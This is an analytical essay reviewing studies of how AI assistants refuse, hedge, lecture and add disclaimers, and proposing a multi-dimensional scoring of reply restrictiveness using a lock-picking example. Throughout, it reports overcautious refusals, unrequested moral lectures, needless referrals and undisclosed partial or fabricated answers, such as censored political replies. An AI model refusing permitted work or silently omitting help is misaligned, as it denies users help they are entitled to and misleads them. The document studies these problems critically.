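In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that models seldom gave the partial answers that participants preferred. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 45 questions that look harmless and 440 that look harmful but are harmless in the right context. The GPT-4 models used bare refusals the most, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect, and OLMo 2 was the most cautious overall. Partial answers were less common than any kind of refusal, especially when the user stated a malicious motive.

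They also tested how GPT-4o and five reward models scored the replies. Reward models are programs that score replies during training so that an assistant learns to produce high-scoring ones. The models often ranked partial answers last, and several ranked bare refusals first when the user had a malicious motive. Zheng and colleagues think this partly explains why assistants rarely give partial answers, and they want training to reward what users prefer.

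That advice seems risky for the partial answers tested in the experiment. A developer who rewarded vague replies that pass for cooperation would train an assistant to hide its refusals. The low scores may have been deserved, since a reply about "numerous environmental factors" doesn't help anyone. Partial answers that give specific help and state what they leave out might score better with reward models and would conceal less, but the experiment didn't include any.

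These results describe models from 2025, and the way models refuse can vary a lot even within one family. Li and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and the larger Qwen3-32B in 61%. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode cut its share of bare refusals from 18% to 9%. Training has changed too. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that human reviewers found models that aim for a safe, helpful answer more useful than models trained to refuse.

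Partial answers are also hard to spot by their length. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which proposes a way to make models safer, includes a test on harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals. The model gave partial refusals to 2.2% of them before safety tuning and to 9.7% with the proposed method. The median reply was 48 characters for a full refusal, 2,227 for a partial refusal and 2,787 for a full answer.

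### Unannounced limits on political questions

Political questions provide some of the clearest examples of assistants omitting information without saying so. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. They tested the models in 2023 and 2025, and generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

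When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan, DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and ChatGLM refused 60%, about 36%, 32% and 10% of them, respectively, while no other model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' replies were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. Shorter replies may contain less information, or may just be concise.

Pan and Xu then counted replies that didn't convey the key facts of the correct answer. These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's replies and about 8% of BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. Some of these replies disputed the question's premise, as when a model said that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the subject, such as a reply about internet censorship which said that the government manages the internet according to the law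 but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A few were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

A count of refusals would treat all three kinds of reply as answers, although each withholds what the user wanted to know. The invented reply is the hardest to detect, because a user who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo gets a complete and confident answer. Pan and Xu similarly argue that people who already know the history may ask such questions to test a model, while people trying to learn it have no way to notice the gap.

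The study is observational and doesn't prove that Chinese regulation caused these replies. A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, and years of censorship have removed some facts from the Chinese text that models learn from. The differences shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology isn't the whole explanation. Asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than where the model came from, so the language of the training text probably isn't the whole explanation either.

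Models can also hide influences unrelated to any government. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a model's own values shape its answers. In one task, the models' numerical estimates leaned towards the outcome they favoured, and almost none of the biased replies mentioned this influence.

Pan and Xu used APIs, the interfaces that companies provide for programmers, so they may have missed limits that apply only on the chatbot websites most people use. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the two and found systematic differences in how they moderate content. A developer who wants to know how restrictive a chatbot is for its users should therefore also test it on the website.

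## Measuring the cost of caveats, warnings and moral lectures

Zheng and colleagues did not test lectures, so evidence for the complaint that a lecture can burden a user more than a refusal must come from elsewhere. A typical version of the complaint comes from people who use an assistant to think aloud. For example, a user who has been discussing science moves on to astrology. The conversation is very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the user already knows what scientists think of astrology, but the assistant still explains why it doesn't work. It treats the user's curiosity as a lapse of judgement and may become evasive when the user tries to rephrase the question.

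Lectures also mostly reach people who don't need them. Few people who ask about locks are burglars, and a paragraph on respecting other people's homes is unlikely to stop those who are.

Other users reply that the lectures are easy to stop, because the assistant drops the subject when they say they aren't interested in its opinion. Those who complain answer that they shouldn't have to find the right words before an assistant takes them seriously. But some of them say they would rather hear an assistant's concerns than have it end the conversation, which suggests that they mind refusals more than lectures.

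The complaint combines three claims:

1. A lecture makes a refusal worse.
2. A lecture makes an answer worse.
3. A full answer with a lecture is worse than a bare refusal.

Four of the replies to the lock question would be enough to test all of this: the full answer and the bare refusal, each with and without the lecture about breaking into people's homes. Someone can believe that lectures make both answers and refusals worse without believing that an answer with a lecture is worse than no answer. It is worse only if the lecture's drawbacks for the user outweigh the answer's value to them.

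### Lectures in refusals

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate different ways of turning down a request. One of their two studies dealt with the technical limits of language models, and the other with requests that a model's policies prohibit. They compared four styles of denial: baseline (brief, with no reason given), factual, diverting and opinionated.

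Participants found the brief denial significantly more frustrating, and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which sounds much like a redirection. The opinionated style is probably the closest to a refusal with a moral lecture, and it apparently frustrated people less than the brief denial did. So the shortest refusal is probably not always the best.

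A model can voice an opinion without judging the person who asked. A lecture also usually gives a reason for the refusal, at least by implication. A user who reads that breaking into someone's home is a terrible violation can work out why the assistant refused, whereas a bare refusal gives no reason. People who prefer the lecture to a bare refusal may be tolerating the preaching because they want the reason. It would be fairer to compare the lecture with a refusal that includes an explanation.

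Pasch has far more data but less control over it. He took 49,938 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, each to a single request, and sorted them with a classifier he trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies. He calls a refusal or disclaimer ethical if it involves safety, the law or morals, and technical if it involves something the model can't do or doesn't know. A disclaimer, unlike a refusal, accompanies an attempt at the task.

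| Reply | Number | Share of votes won | Share won against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 4% |

The empty cell, which compares ordinary answers with each other, would have a win rate of roughly 35%. About 31% of votes on ordinary answers were ties, and wins and losses must split the rest equally.

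Ethical refusals did much worse than technical ones. Pasch suggests that users see an ethical refusal as a judgment of their intentions and a technical one as an ordinary limitation. That would support the complaint, but there are other explanations. His ethical refusals include replies such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" to a question about hacking, which contains no moral remark. The rival answers also differed. A model that can't look up today's gold price doesn't lose much to a rival that makes one up, but a model that refuses to tell a rude joke is compared with one that tells it.

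Length is a better measure of the effect of lectures, though still a rough one. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more votes, a large gain for replies that won only 8% on average. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals. Ethical refusals also did slightly better when their wording was closer to the user's request. Long refusals contain reasons, offers of help and moral remarks in unknown proportions, so we can conclude only that the moral remarks didn't cancel out the benefit of everything else.

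People were also more tolerant when they could see why a model might refuse. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as sexual, violent, hateful and illegal material. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes when the request was flagged and 7% when it wasn't. Unflagged requests made up 70% of the total and included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. If lectures work the same way, the lecture about burglary will annoy a user who asked about locks more than a user who asked how to rob a house.

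Even a polite refusal can feel like a lecture, and its wording may explain why. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) used a branch of linguistics that analyses how people express evaluations to study how chatbots regulate moral values when they refuse unsafe requests. The refusals typically opened with an apology, then escalated to advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

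The word "important" can imply criticism. An assistant that tells someone "It's important to respect other people's property" implies that they might not, and a coder who looks only for open criticism will miss this. Zappavigna analysed texts, not readers, so the study doesn't show how many users take offence. The apologetic openings may also be out of date, since Li and colleagues found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic hardly ever apologise but still criticise often.

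### Moral remarks and blunt advice in answers

Adding an ethical disclaimer to an answer seems to lose it some votes. Replies with such a disclaimer won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, whereas another ordinary answer would have won about 35%. Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for the competing models, reply length and how closely the replies matched the request. There, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points and an ethical refusal by more than 37.

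Part of the 7 points may reflect what the replies left out rather than the disclaimer, because Pasch counts a reply as a disclaimer even if the model attempts the task only partially or hypothetically. Holding length constant also means comparing a reply that spends forty words on the dangers of gambling with an equally long reply that spends them on the betting formula. But a caveat added under an answer usually doesn't replace forty words of that answer.

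The remarks may also have been fairly gentle. In Pasch's example, a model says that it doesn't encourage gambling and then gives the betting formulas the user asked for. That disclaimer is much milder than a lecture on how decent people behave.

The evidence on sharper wording comes from an experiment about advice. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten your freedom to choose, in 158 people in the United States. Each participant imagined two situations, such as being about to order a large fast-food meal despite having high blood pressure and having resolved to eat better. They told a chatbot what they intended to do, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles.

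The direct chatbot gave orders: "You should not buy a new larger television. You should save your money instead." The polite one asked whether the user had considered something else, sometimes after saying that it respected their choice. In the third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, the chatbot let its disapproval slip, corrected itself and made a mild suggestion. For example, it might call the user's choice "less nutritious", hesitate, and propose a veggie wrap. Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales.

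| Rating | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The third style, the most relevant to lectures, made a suggestion nearly as mild as the polite chatbot's but added a hint of disapproval. That was apparently enough to make people as angry as a direct order did. This supports scoring judgement separately from steering, since a developer could remove every "should" from an assistant's replies and still leave users feeling judged. But the hesitations may also have annoyed people because they can seem staged, and the questions about threats to freedom included one about manipulation.

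The experiment probably understates the effect of a real lecture. The chatbots' messages were one or two sentences long, and participants only had to imagine wanting the burger. In the scenario, they had also already decided to follow the advice, so the chatbot was holding them to their own plan, whereas the lecture about burglary warns the user against something they never meant to do. However, anger was low in all three groups. Every participant also got advice of some kind, so the results show the effect of bluntness but not how much people mind getting advice at all.

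Politeness also has a drawback, because some participants found the polite chatbot boring. Cox and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Carpenter and Pascual, who made a direct request and then told people they were free to refuse. People found this less threatening than a direct request alone or a polite one, and complied more. An assistant that thinks a locksmith would be the better choice could say so and add four words, "it's up to you."

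### A lectured answer against a bare refusal

None of these studies is a controlled comparison between a full answer that includes a lecture and a bare refusal of the same request. Pasch's votes come closest, and they are evidence against the claim that the answer with a lecture is worse. Against ordinary answers, replies with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of votes and ethical refusals won 4%. Replies with a disclaimer won 38% of votes overall, so they must have won more than 38% against opponents that weren't ordinary answers, many of which Pasch thinks were refusals.

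These figures are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. Only 2.9% of the hand-labelled replies were ethical disclaimers, which left about a hundred examples for training and testing the classifier. It was 88% accurate across all five categories but may have been less accurate on one this rare. The two kinds of reply were also responses to different requests, and a model may be more likely to add a disclaimer and carry on when the request is mild.

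Votes could also miss the harm that matters most here, which is that a lecture may make people hesitate before asking something similar again. A Chatbot Arena visitor who votes for an answer containing a lecture has got the answer they wanted, and the vote doesn't record any such hesitation.

Still, the claim could easily be true of some users. A user who gets a bare refusal can look elsewhere, so an immediate answer only saves them the trouble of searching. A hobbyist who can find a lock-picking video in a minute might reasonably prefer a one-sentence refusal to instructions that come with a page-long lecture about people who pick locks. Someone locked out at midnight with a nearly dead phone would surely take the instructions, lecture included. The length of the lecture probably matters too.

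An experiment could measure the point at which the preference reverses. Researchers would randomly give people one of the four lock replies, varying how badly they needed the answer and whether the lecture ran to a sentence, a paragraph or a page. Each participant would then say which of the other replies they would have preferred. A week later, the researchers could invite everyone to ask the same assistant another question and count how many did. Ideally, participants would have a task of their own with some money at stake.

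### Advice to see a professional

Most of the unrequested text that users see is probably routine warnings, such as a suggestion to ask a doctor. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues measured how often models give such warnings when people ask about mental health in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026). They wrote 19 descriptions of cases of conditions such as depression, insomnia and panic disorder, each in three versions, as if from a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. Each version ended with one of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medication. They sent every combination three times to each of 41 models and got 35,055 replies.

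The models recommended consulting a professional in 85% of replies. They did so in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, and in 66% of replies to clinicians. In 11% of replies, they added that they weren't doctors or weren't qualified to give medical advice.

The 85% figure is probably too high. A language model did the counting. In a sample that people also checked, it found advice to see a professional in 85% of replies, while the human coders found it in 74%. The coders agreed only moderately about what counted as such advice. They had much less trouble recognising statements in the replies that the model wasn't a doctor.

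Treating all of this advice as a caveat would also be unfair. When a patient who has been depressed for four months asks "What would you recommend for me?", seeing a doctor is a good recommendation. The same advice is harder to defend when it's given to a clinician. A referral to a specialist can make sense, but it's hard to believe that two-thirds of these replies to clinicians needed one.

Some models adapted to the person asking. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a professional in 86% of replies to patients and 18% of replies to clinicians, while Grok 4.3 did so in 98% and 95%. The statement that the model isn't a doctor varied even more across models. Twenty-one models made it in fewer than 2% of replies, and Qwen 3.5 Plus made it in 91%. For patients, the rate fell from 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it was 40% for Grok 4.6. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern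 across developers or generations. Since so many models rarely make the statement, it seems that developers can train it away.

Models can also advise seeing a professional instead of giving information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, models recommended the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure was 79%, so the models could produce the information. When models mentioned the drug to patients and caregivers, they usually also mentioned a prescriber (191 of 265 mentions) but almost never gave a dose (4 of 265). They gave clinicians a dose in 70 of 240 mentions.

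A patient who reads "talk to your doctor about options" may not realise that there is one approved drug and that the assistant left it out. In that case, the reply withholds help and hides the omission, and a coder who scored the advice only by its reading time would miss most of the restriction. Some of the difference between the replies to clinicians and patients could come from the wording of the questions rather than from who seemed to be asking, because the clinicians' descriptions named the diagnosis and used professional shorthand, while the patients wrote casually and misspelled words.

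### Whether people heed disclaimers

If a disclaimer changes what people believe or do, it may be worth the attention it takes. Todkar (2026) looked for such an effect in *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study with 52 participants, who read short passages about finance, health or AI systems. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one at the top, in small type at the end or in bold at the end. The participants then rated how much they trusted each passage and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

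The placement of the disclaimer did not significantly affect its reported influence. On a five-point scale, participants rated the influence at 3.40 for bold text, 3.26 for a banner at the top, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Participants who saw no disclaimer could not have been influenced by one, so the question was probably measuring something else, perhaps general caution.

Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can raise trust. Some participants said that a warning about possible errors made an AI system seem honest and aware of its limits. This could well happen, but the evidence comes only from open-ended comments, and the ratings don't show it. Nearly all the passages were also harmless general information, so participants had little to be suspicious of.

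Warnings do seem to work in other studies. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which warnings helped people notice false claims, and other research in which people relied less on a language model that began with "I'm not sure, but...". That phrase applies to a particular answer, which may explain why people take it more seriously than a standard notice. It would presumably lose its effect if an assistant opened every answer with it.

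### Reminders that the assistant is a machine

New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. Legislators hope this will keep people from becoming too attached to the chatbots. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against this reasoning.

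They point out that people who form relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't a person who could judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken. They also fear that people who feel a chatbot is their only support may feel lonelier when told that no one is there, which in extreme cases could contribute to thoughts of suicide. They accept that reminders can be useful, and think reminders do less harm in less emotional conversations.

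This is an argument that nobody has yet tested by checking which reminders do harm, or when, but it raises a problem for scoring. "Remember that I'm an AI" is five words long, contains no criticism and tells the user nothing false, so a coder would grade it only as a light demand on attention. But the reminder is meant to make the user less attached, a goal they may not share. Even without the word "should", it should also count as steering.

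### Telling a useful caveat from a ritual one

The best argument for caveats is that some answers would be misleading without them. In Flathers and colleagues' study, 541 replies about anxiety mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug shouldn't be the first choice. A patient who asks about medication needs this information, so a coder shouldn't count it as unrequested text, and leaving it out would be withholding help.

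A caveat can also let an assistant say more. When asked about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, models mentioned deep brain stimulation, which involves surgery, in 95% of replies. They rated it as a poor first choice and nearly always explained that doctors reserve it for patients for whom other treatments have failed. Without that caveat, the models would have had to either recommend brain surgery too freely or leave it out.

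A warning makes an answer safer only when the danger is that the user will make a mistake. A warning about dependence can protect a patient who didn't know the drug was addictive. A burglar already knows that burglary is illegal, so a warning that says so won't protect anyone and can't make a developer more comfortable about explaining how to open a lock.

A useful caveat tells the user something they may not know and could change what they do. A ritual caveat does neither, and a quick way to spot one is to paste it under a different answer on the same general subject. If it fits just as well there, it probably wasn't written with this user in mind.

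| Caveat | Does it fit other answers equally well? | Could it change what this user does? |
|---|---|---|
| "If you rent, check with your landlord first", under the steps for opening a lock | No | Yes, if they rent |
| "Breaking into houses is a crime", under the same steps | Yes, any answer about locks | No |
| A warning about dependence, after the name of a sedative | No, it would be wrong for many drugs | Yes, they might take it for less time |
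| "This is general information, not medical advice" | Yes, any answer about health | Hardly |
| "Consult a professional", to a psychiatrist | Yes | Rarely |
| "See a doctor", to someone who has had untreated depression for months | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows why pasting is only a first check. "See a doctor" would fit under thousands of answers, but this patient may not have thought of going or may need encouragement. When the two columns disagree, the deciding test should be whether the caveat could change what the user does.

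Even a useful caveat takes a little of the reader's attention, and a developer can use the test to judge whether the caveat is worth it. If a thousand people each spend four seconds reading the sentence about the landlord, that takes about 67 minutes in total. The sentence is worth including if it saves just two of them an hour's argument with a landlord. "Breaking into houses is a crime" takes less time to read, but it's hard to think of a reader it would help.

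The assistant often can't tell what a user already knows, so it will sometimes give a useful caveat to someone who doesn't need it. If a caveat about landlords begins with "If you rent", homeowners can skip the rest, and the assistant doesn't have to assume whether the user rents. Repetition is easier to avoid because the assistant can see the conversation. Once it has warned a patient that a sedative can cause dependence, it can answer their next question about the drug without repeating the warning.

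## Combining the scores into an order

After a coder grades replies on the six dimensions, each reply has six scores but no rank. Dominance is a good first method to try because it needs no weights. We can apply it to the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected from 480 people, with seven numbers for each kind of reply.

### Dominance in real ratings

Participants rated the partial answer better than the redirection, the explained refusal and the bare refusal on all seven measures, so it dominates all three. The bare refusal did worst on all seven, so every other kind of reply dominates it. The explained refusal and the redirection each did better on some measures:

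| Rating | Which did better | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Redirection | 0.29 |
| Disturbance | Redirection | 0.10 |
| Frustration | Redirection | 0.04 |
| Satisfaction | Explained refusal | 0.06 |
| Willingness to use again | Explained refusal | 0.06 |
| Ethical appropriateness | Explained refusal | 0.26 |
| Transparency | Explained refusal | 0.67 |

Neither dominates the other, so the ratings give a partial order in which one pair has no ranking.

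Several of these gaps are too small to rely on. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, the difference between a full answer and each other kind of reply had a standard error of 0.08. For a difference between two of the other kinds, the standard error is about 0.10, because the study had only a quarter as many replies of each of those kinds as full answers. If the seven ratings are roughly as noisy, any gap under 0.2 could be chance, including those in satisfaction, willingness, frustration and disturbance. The ratings still conflict, because the redirection leads on helpfulness and the explained refusal leads on appropriateness and transparency, all by more than 0.2.

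The partial answer's dominance is also uncertain. It beat the explained refusal on transparency by only 0.16, and when participants played a malicious user, the explained refusal led by 0.22. Users can't rate these partial answers lower for gaps they don't notice, so a reply can dominate another on users' ratings and still be more restrictive.

### How a weight settles the order

To rank the explained refusal and the redirection, someone has to decide how much each measure matters. Suppose that only helpfulness and transparency count, with weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on transparency. The cost of each reply is its weighted shortfall from the full answer:

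$$C_{\text{redirection}} = 2.79w + 1.77(1-w)$$

$$C_{\text{explained}} = 3.08w + 1.10(1-w)$$

The two costs are equal when

$$0.67(1-w) = 0.29w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{0.67}{0.96} \approx 0.70$$

The user loses less from the redirection than from the explained refusal only when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.70. At that weight, one point of helpfulness matters as much as about 2.3 points of transparency.

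This threshold could lie anywhere from 0.49 to 0.91 if each gap is off by up to 0.2. It also depends on the user's role. For people playing a benign user, the redirection led by 0.44 on helpfulness and the explained refusal led by 0.42 on transparency, which puts the threshold at about 0.49. For people playing a malicious user, the leads were 0.14 and 0.91, which puts it at about 0.87. A developer who chose a weight of 0.7 would therefore redirect the first group and refuse the second with an explanation.

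Weighting all seven measures equally is still a choice, and it practically ties the explained refusal with the redirection, at average shortfalls of 2.00 and 2.09 points. It also counts much the same reaction three times, because people who found a reply helpful tended to be satisfied with it and willing to use the chatbot again.

### Scores for the nine lock replies

The table below gives scores from 0 (none) to 3 (serious) for the nine replies to the lock question, assuming the user has lost the key to their own front door. The scores are illustrative, and nobody has checked them with users.

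| Reply | Help withheld | Concealment | Lack of recourse | Attention cost | Judgement | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with one relevant caveat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with moral lecture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Disclosed partial answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undisclosed partial answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
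| Redirection | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explained refusal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with moral lecture | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The caveat about the landlord gets no points for steering, since a renter presumably wants to avoid paying for damage. The lecture gets one point because it tells users to examine their motives, which they didn't set out to do. The explained refusal scores 0 for lack of recourse, assuming the assistant will give the steps once the user says whose lock it is. The refusal with a lecture scores slightly lower for lack of recourse than the bare refusal, because the lecture mentions burglary and the user can guess from that why the assistant refused.

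The nine replies form 36 pairs. In 19 pairs one reply dominates the other, and in the remaining 17 neither does. The full answer dominates every other reply. The disclosed partial answer dominates the redirection, which dominates both the bare refusal and the undisclosed partial answer. The explained refusal dominates both the bare refusal and the refusal with a lecture.

So there is a least restrictive reply, but no single most restrictive one. The undisclosed partial answer, the bare refusal and the refusal with a lecture dominate no other reply. They are bad in different ways. The first misleads the user, the second leaves them with nothing, and the third also insults them.

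Strict dominance can be too cautious. It can't rank the full answer with the landlord caveat as less restrictive than the bare refusal, because the caveat takes four seconds to read and the refusal adds nothing to read. Yet almost anyone who is locked out would readily choose the answer. Assuming that one grade of help withheld matters at least as much as one grade of attention required solves this problem. The answer with the caveat then ranks as less restrictive than both partial answers, the redirection, the bare refusal and the explained refusal, which leaves 12 pairs without an order. That assumption is a value judgement, but a much weaker one than a full set of weights.

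### Adding useless text

Adding useless text to a reply always makes it more restrictive, whatever the weights. Call a piece of text useless if it gives the user no part of the help they asked for, doesn't disclose a gap, offers no reason or way to contest the decision, and doesn't soften anything else in the reply. Take a reply with scores $a_1, \dots, a_6$ and add some useless text to get a reply with scores $b_1, \dots, b_6$. The text can't lower help withheld, concealment or lack of recourse, because it contains nothing that would. It can't lower attention cost, judgement or steering either, since each of these measures a burden that text adds. Therefore

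$$a_i \le b_i \text{ for every } i$$

and attention cost goes up as soon as the text is long enough to earn a higher grade. The shorter reply dominates.

A developer can therefore cut the lecture from a full answer or an explained refusal without first deciding how much an insult matters compared with a missing step. But a lecture after a bare refusal has a little use because it hints at the reason, so the developer should replace it with a plain reason rather than just delete it.

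The result doesn't help with the lectured full answer and the bare refusal, which are different actions. The lectured answer scores worse on attention cost, judgement and steering, and the bare refusal scores worse on help withheld and recourse. Write $h$, $r$, $t$, $j$ and $s$ for the weights on help withheld, lack of recourse, attention cost, judgement and steering. If we add up the weighted scores, the lectured answer is more restrictive when

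$$t + 3j + s > 3h + 3r$$

With $r$, $t$ and $s$ all set to 1, this becomes $j > h + \tfrac{1}{3}$. So a lecture is worse than a refusal for people whose dislike of being judged clearly outweighs their need for help. That could describe a hobbyist but is unlikely to describe someone locked out at midnight.

If the lecture is a page long and the user has to search for the steps, attention cost rises from 1 to 3 and the condition becomes $j > h - \tfrac{1}{3}$. Someone who weighs help and judgement equally would then prefer the bare refusal, even though they would have accepted the two-sentence lecture.

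### Three ways to force a single scale

A developer may still want a single ranked list. They could add up the weighted scores, or rank by help withheld and use the other dimensions only to break ties. They could also skip the scores and use the user's own ranking.

The first two methods give quite different lists for the lock replies. The totals in brackets use equal weights. Ties in the right-hand column go to the reply with the lower total on the other five dimensions.

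| Place | Equal weights | Help withheld first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full answer (0) | Full answer |
| 2 | Full answer with caveat (1) | Full answer with caveat |
| 3 | Explained refusal (3) | Full answer with lecture |
| 4 | Disclosed partial answer (4) | Disclosed partial answer |
| 5 | Full answer with lecture (5), tied | Redirection |
| 6 | Redirection (5), tied | Undisclosed partial answer |
| 7 | Bare refusal (6) | Explained refusal |
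| 8 | Undisclosed partial answer (8) | Bare refusal |
| 9 | Refusal with lecture (10) | Refusal with lecture |

The weighted sum depends on how far apart the grades are, which nobody has measured. With grades of 1, 2 and 3, the explained refusal ranks ahead of the disclosed partial answer. With Alexy's 1, 2 and 4 they tie, and if a serious grade counted as 5, the partial answer would rank ahead. The sum also counts the silence of the undisclosed partial answer twice, under concealment and under lack of recourse. If we count it once, that reply's total falls from 8 to 5 and it moves ahead of the bare refusal.

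Ranking first by how much help is withheld avoids most of this and produces an order much like the one many people would choose intuitively. But it lets even a small difference in help outweigh everything else. A full answer buried in three pages of abuse would rank as less restrictive than a courteous answer that leaves out one minor detail and says so. The method also ranks an undisclosed partial answer as less restrictive than an explained refusal, so replacing an honest refusal with an answer that lists the tools but silently omits the steps would count as an improvement.

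Using the user's own ranking seems the most respectful method, and it needs no weights from the developer, but users can't account for differences they don't notice. Nahar and colleagues compared an assistant that never refused with one that gave two explained refusals in 18 replies. The assistant that never refused gave nine false answers, and the other gave eight. People were slightly more satisfied with the one that never refused (3.38 against 3.21 on a five-point scale), though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

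Ratings of single replies can also miss how someone feels about the assistant as a whole. Nahar and colleagues measured their participants' need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People with high and low need for closure preferred answers to refusals by almost the same margin. But those with a high need judged the refusing assistants more harshly overall, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

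People don't always want the same thing either. In *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot refused harmless requests from 22 creative writers, such as for a story outline, in tones ranging from romantic to critical. In the critical tone, it told one writer that it wasn't there to "spoon-feed your narrative laziness". Writers who wanted the AI to be a tool found even its general opinions about relying on AI "scolding", while some who wanted a collaborator found such opinions caring. Others liked the personal criticism because it challenged them. Some wanted encouragement while their ideas were still vague and a challenge later, so one person's ranking could change as they wrote a story. The study examined whether refusals made writers reflect, so it doesn't show that those who welcomed the criticism felt less restricted.

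Even if a developer knew every user's ranking, the rankings might not combine into a single default. Suppose three users rank three of the lock replies like this:

| User | Prefers most | Second | Prefers least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked out at midnight | Full answer with lecture | Redirection | Explained refusal |
| Locked out, can't stand lectures | Redirection | Explained refusal | Full answer with lecture |
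| Hobbyist | Explained refusal | Full answer with lecture | Redirection |

Two of the three prefer the lectured answer to the redirection, two prefer the redirection to the explained refusal, and two prefer the explained refusal to the lectured answer. These majority preferences form a loop, known in voting theory as a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking can satisfy all three majorities.

None of the three methods is good enough to use alone. It seems better to keep the partial order, add only the weights that a particular decision needs, and state those weights so that others can disagree.

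### People in distress

The scores, like the weights, depend on who is asking. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used language models for support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Survey respondents read about refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

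The professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and the users 3.64. Both groups together rated the long-term impact (4.07) above the short-term impact (3.49). These averages are close to the middle of the scale and come from a small sample. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal, and the researchers took the scenarios from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences. The interviews are more useful for a ranking because they show which dimensions people in distress care about.

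Judgement seems to matter more. One user said she felt shame the first time a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. Another was chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he got older when the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized", since he obviously knew that doctors existed. The lock scores would treat that referral as a mild redirection. Criticism is probably even worse for someone already struggling with shame, and Li and colleagues found that language models' refusals generally lean towards criticism rather than softening.

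Concealment can also carry more weight. The user who had felt shame still preferred blunt refusals to soft ones that change the subject, which she called "camouflaged", because she could recognise a blunt refusal and work out what had triggered it. Softer wording can therefore lower a response's judgement score while raising its concealment score.

A referral withholds less help from someone who can use it. One user, who said he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. Another avoided crisis lines because she feared that the police might turn up. She also found the advice to take a walk outside, which some refusals include, insensitive to disabled people. A coder who didn't know these details would give a referral the same score for both users.

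A user's ranking can also depend on when they are asked. The user who came round to the referral would have ranked it as very restrictive on the night and perhaps as mild a month later. His later gratitude may only mean that the referral did him good, and it could still have been restrictive. A developer who wants to measure restrictiveness should ask what the reply took from the person and, separately, whether they are glad of it.

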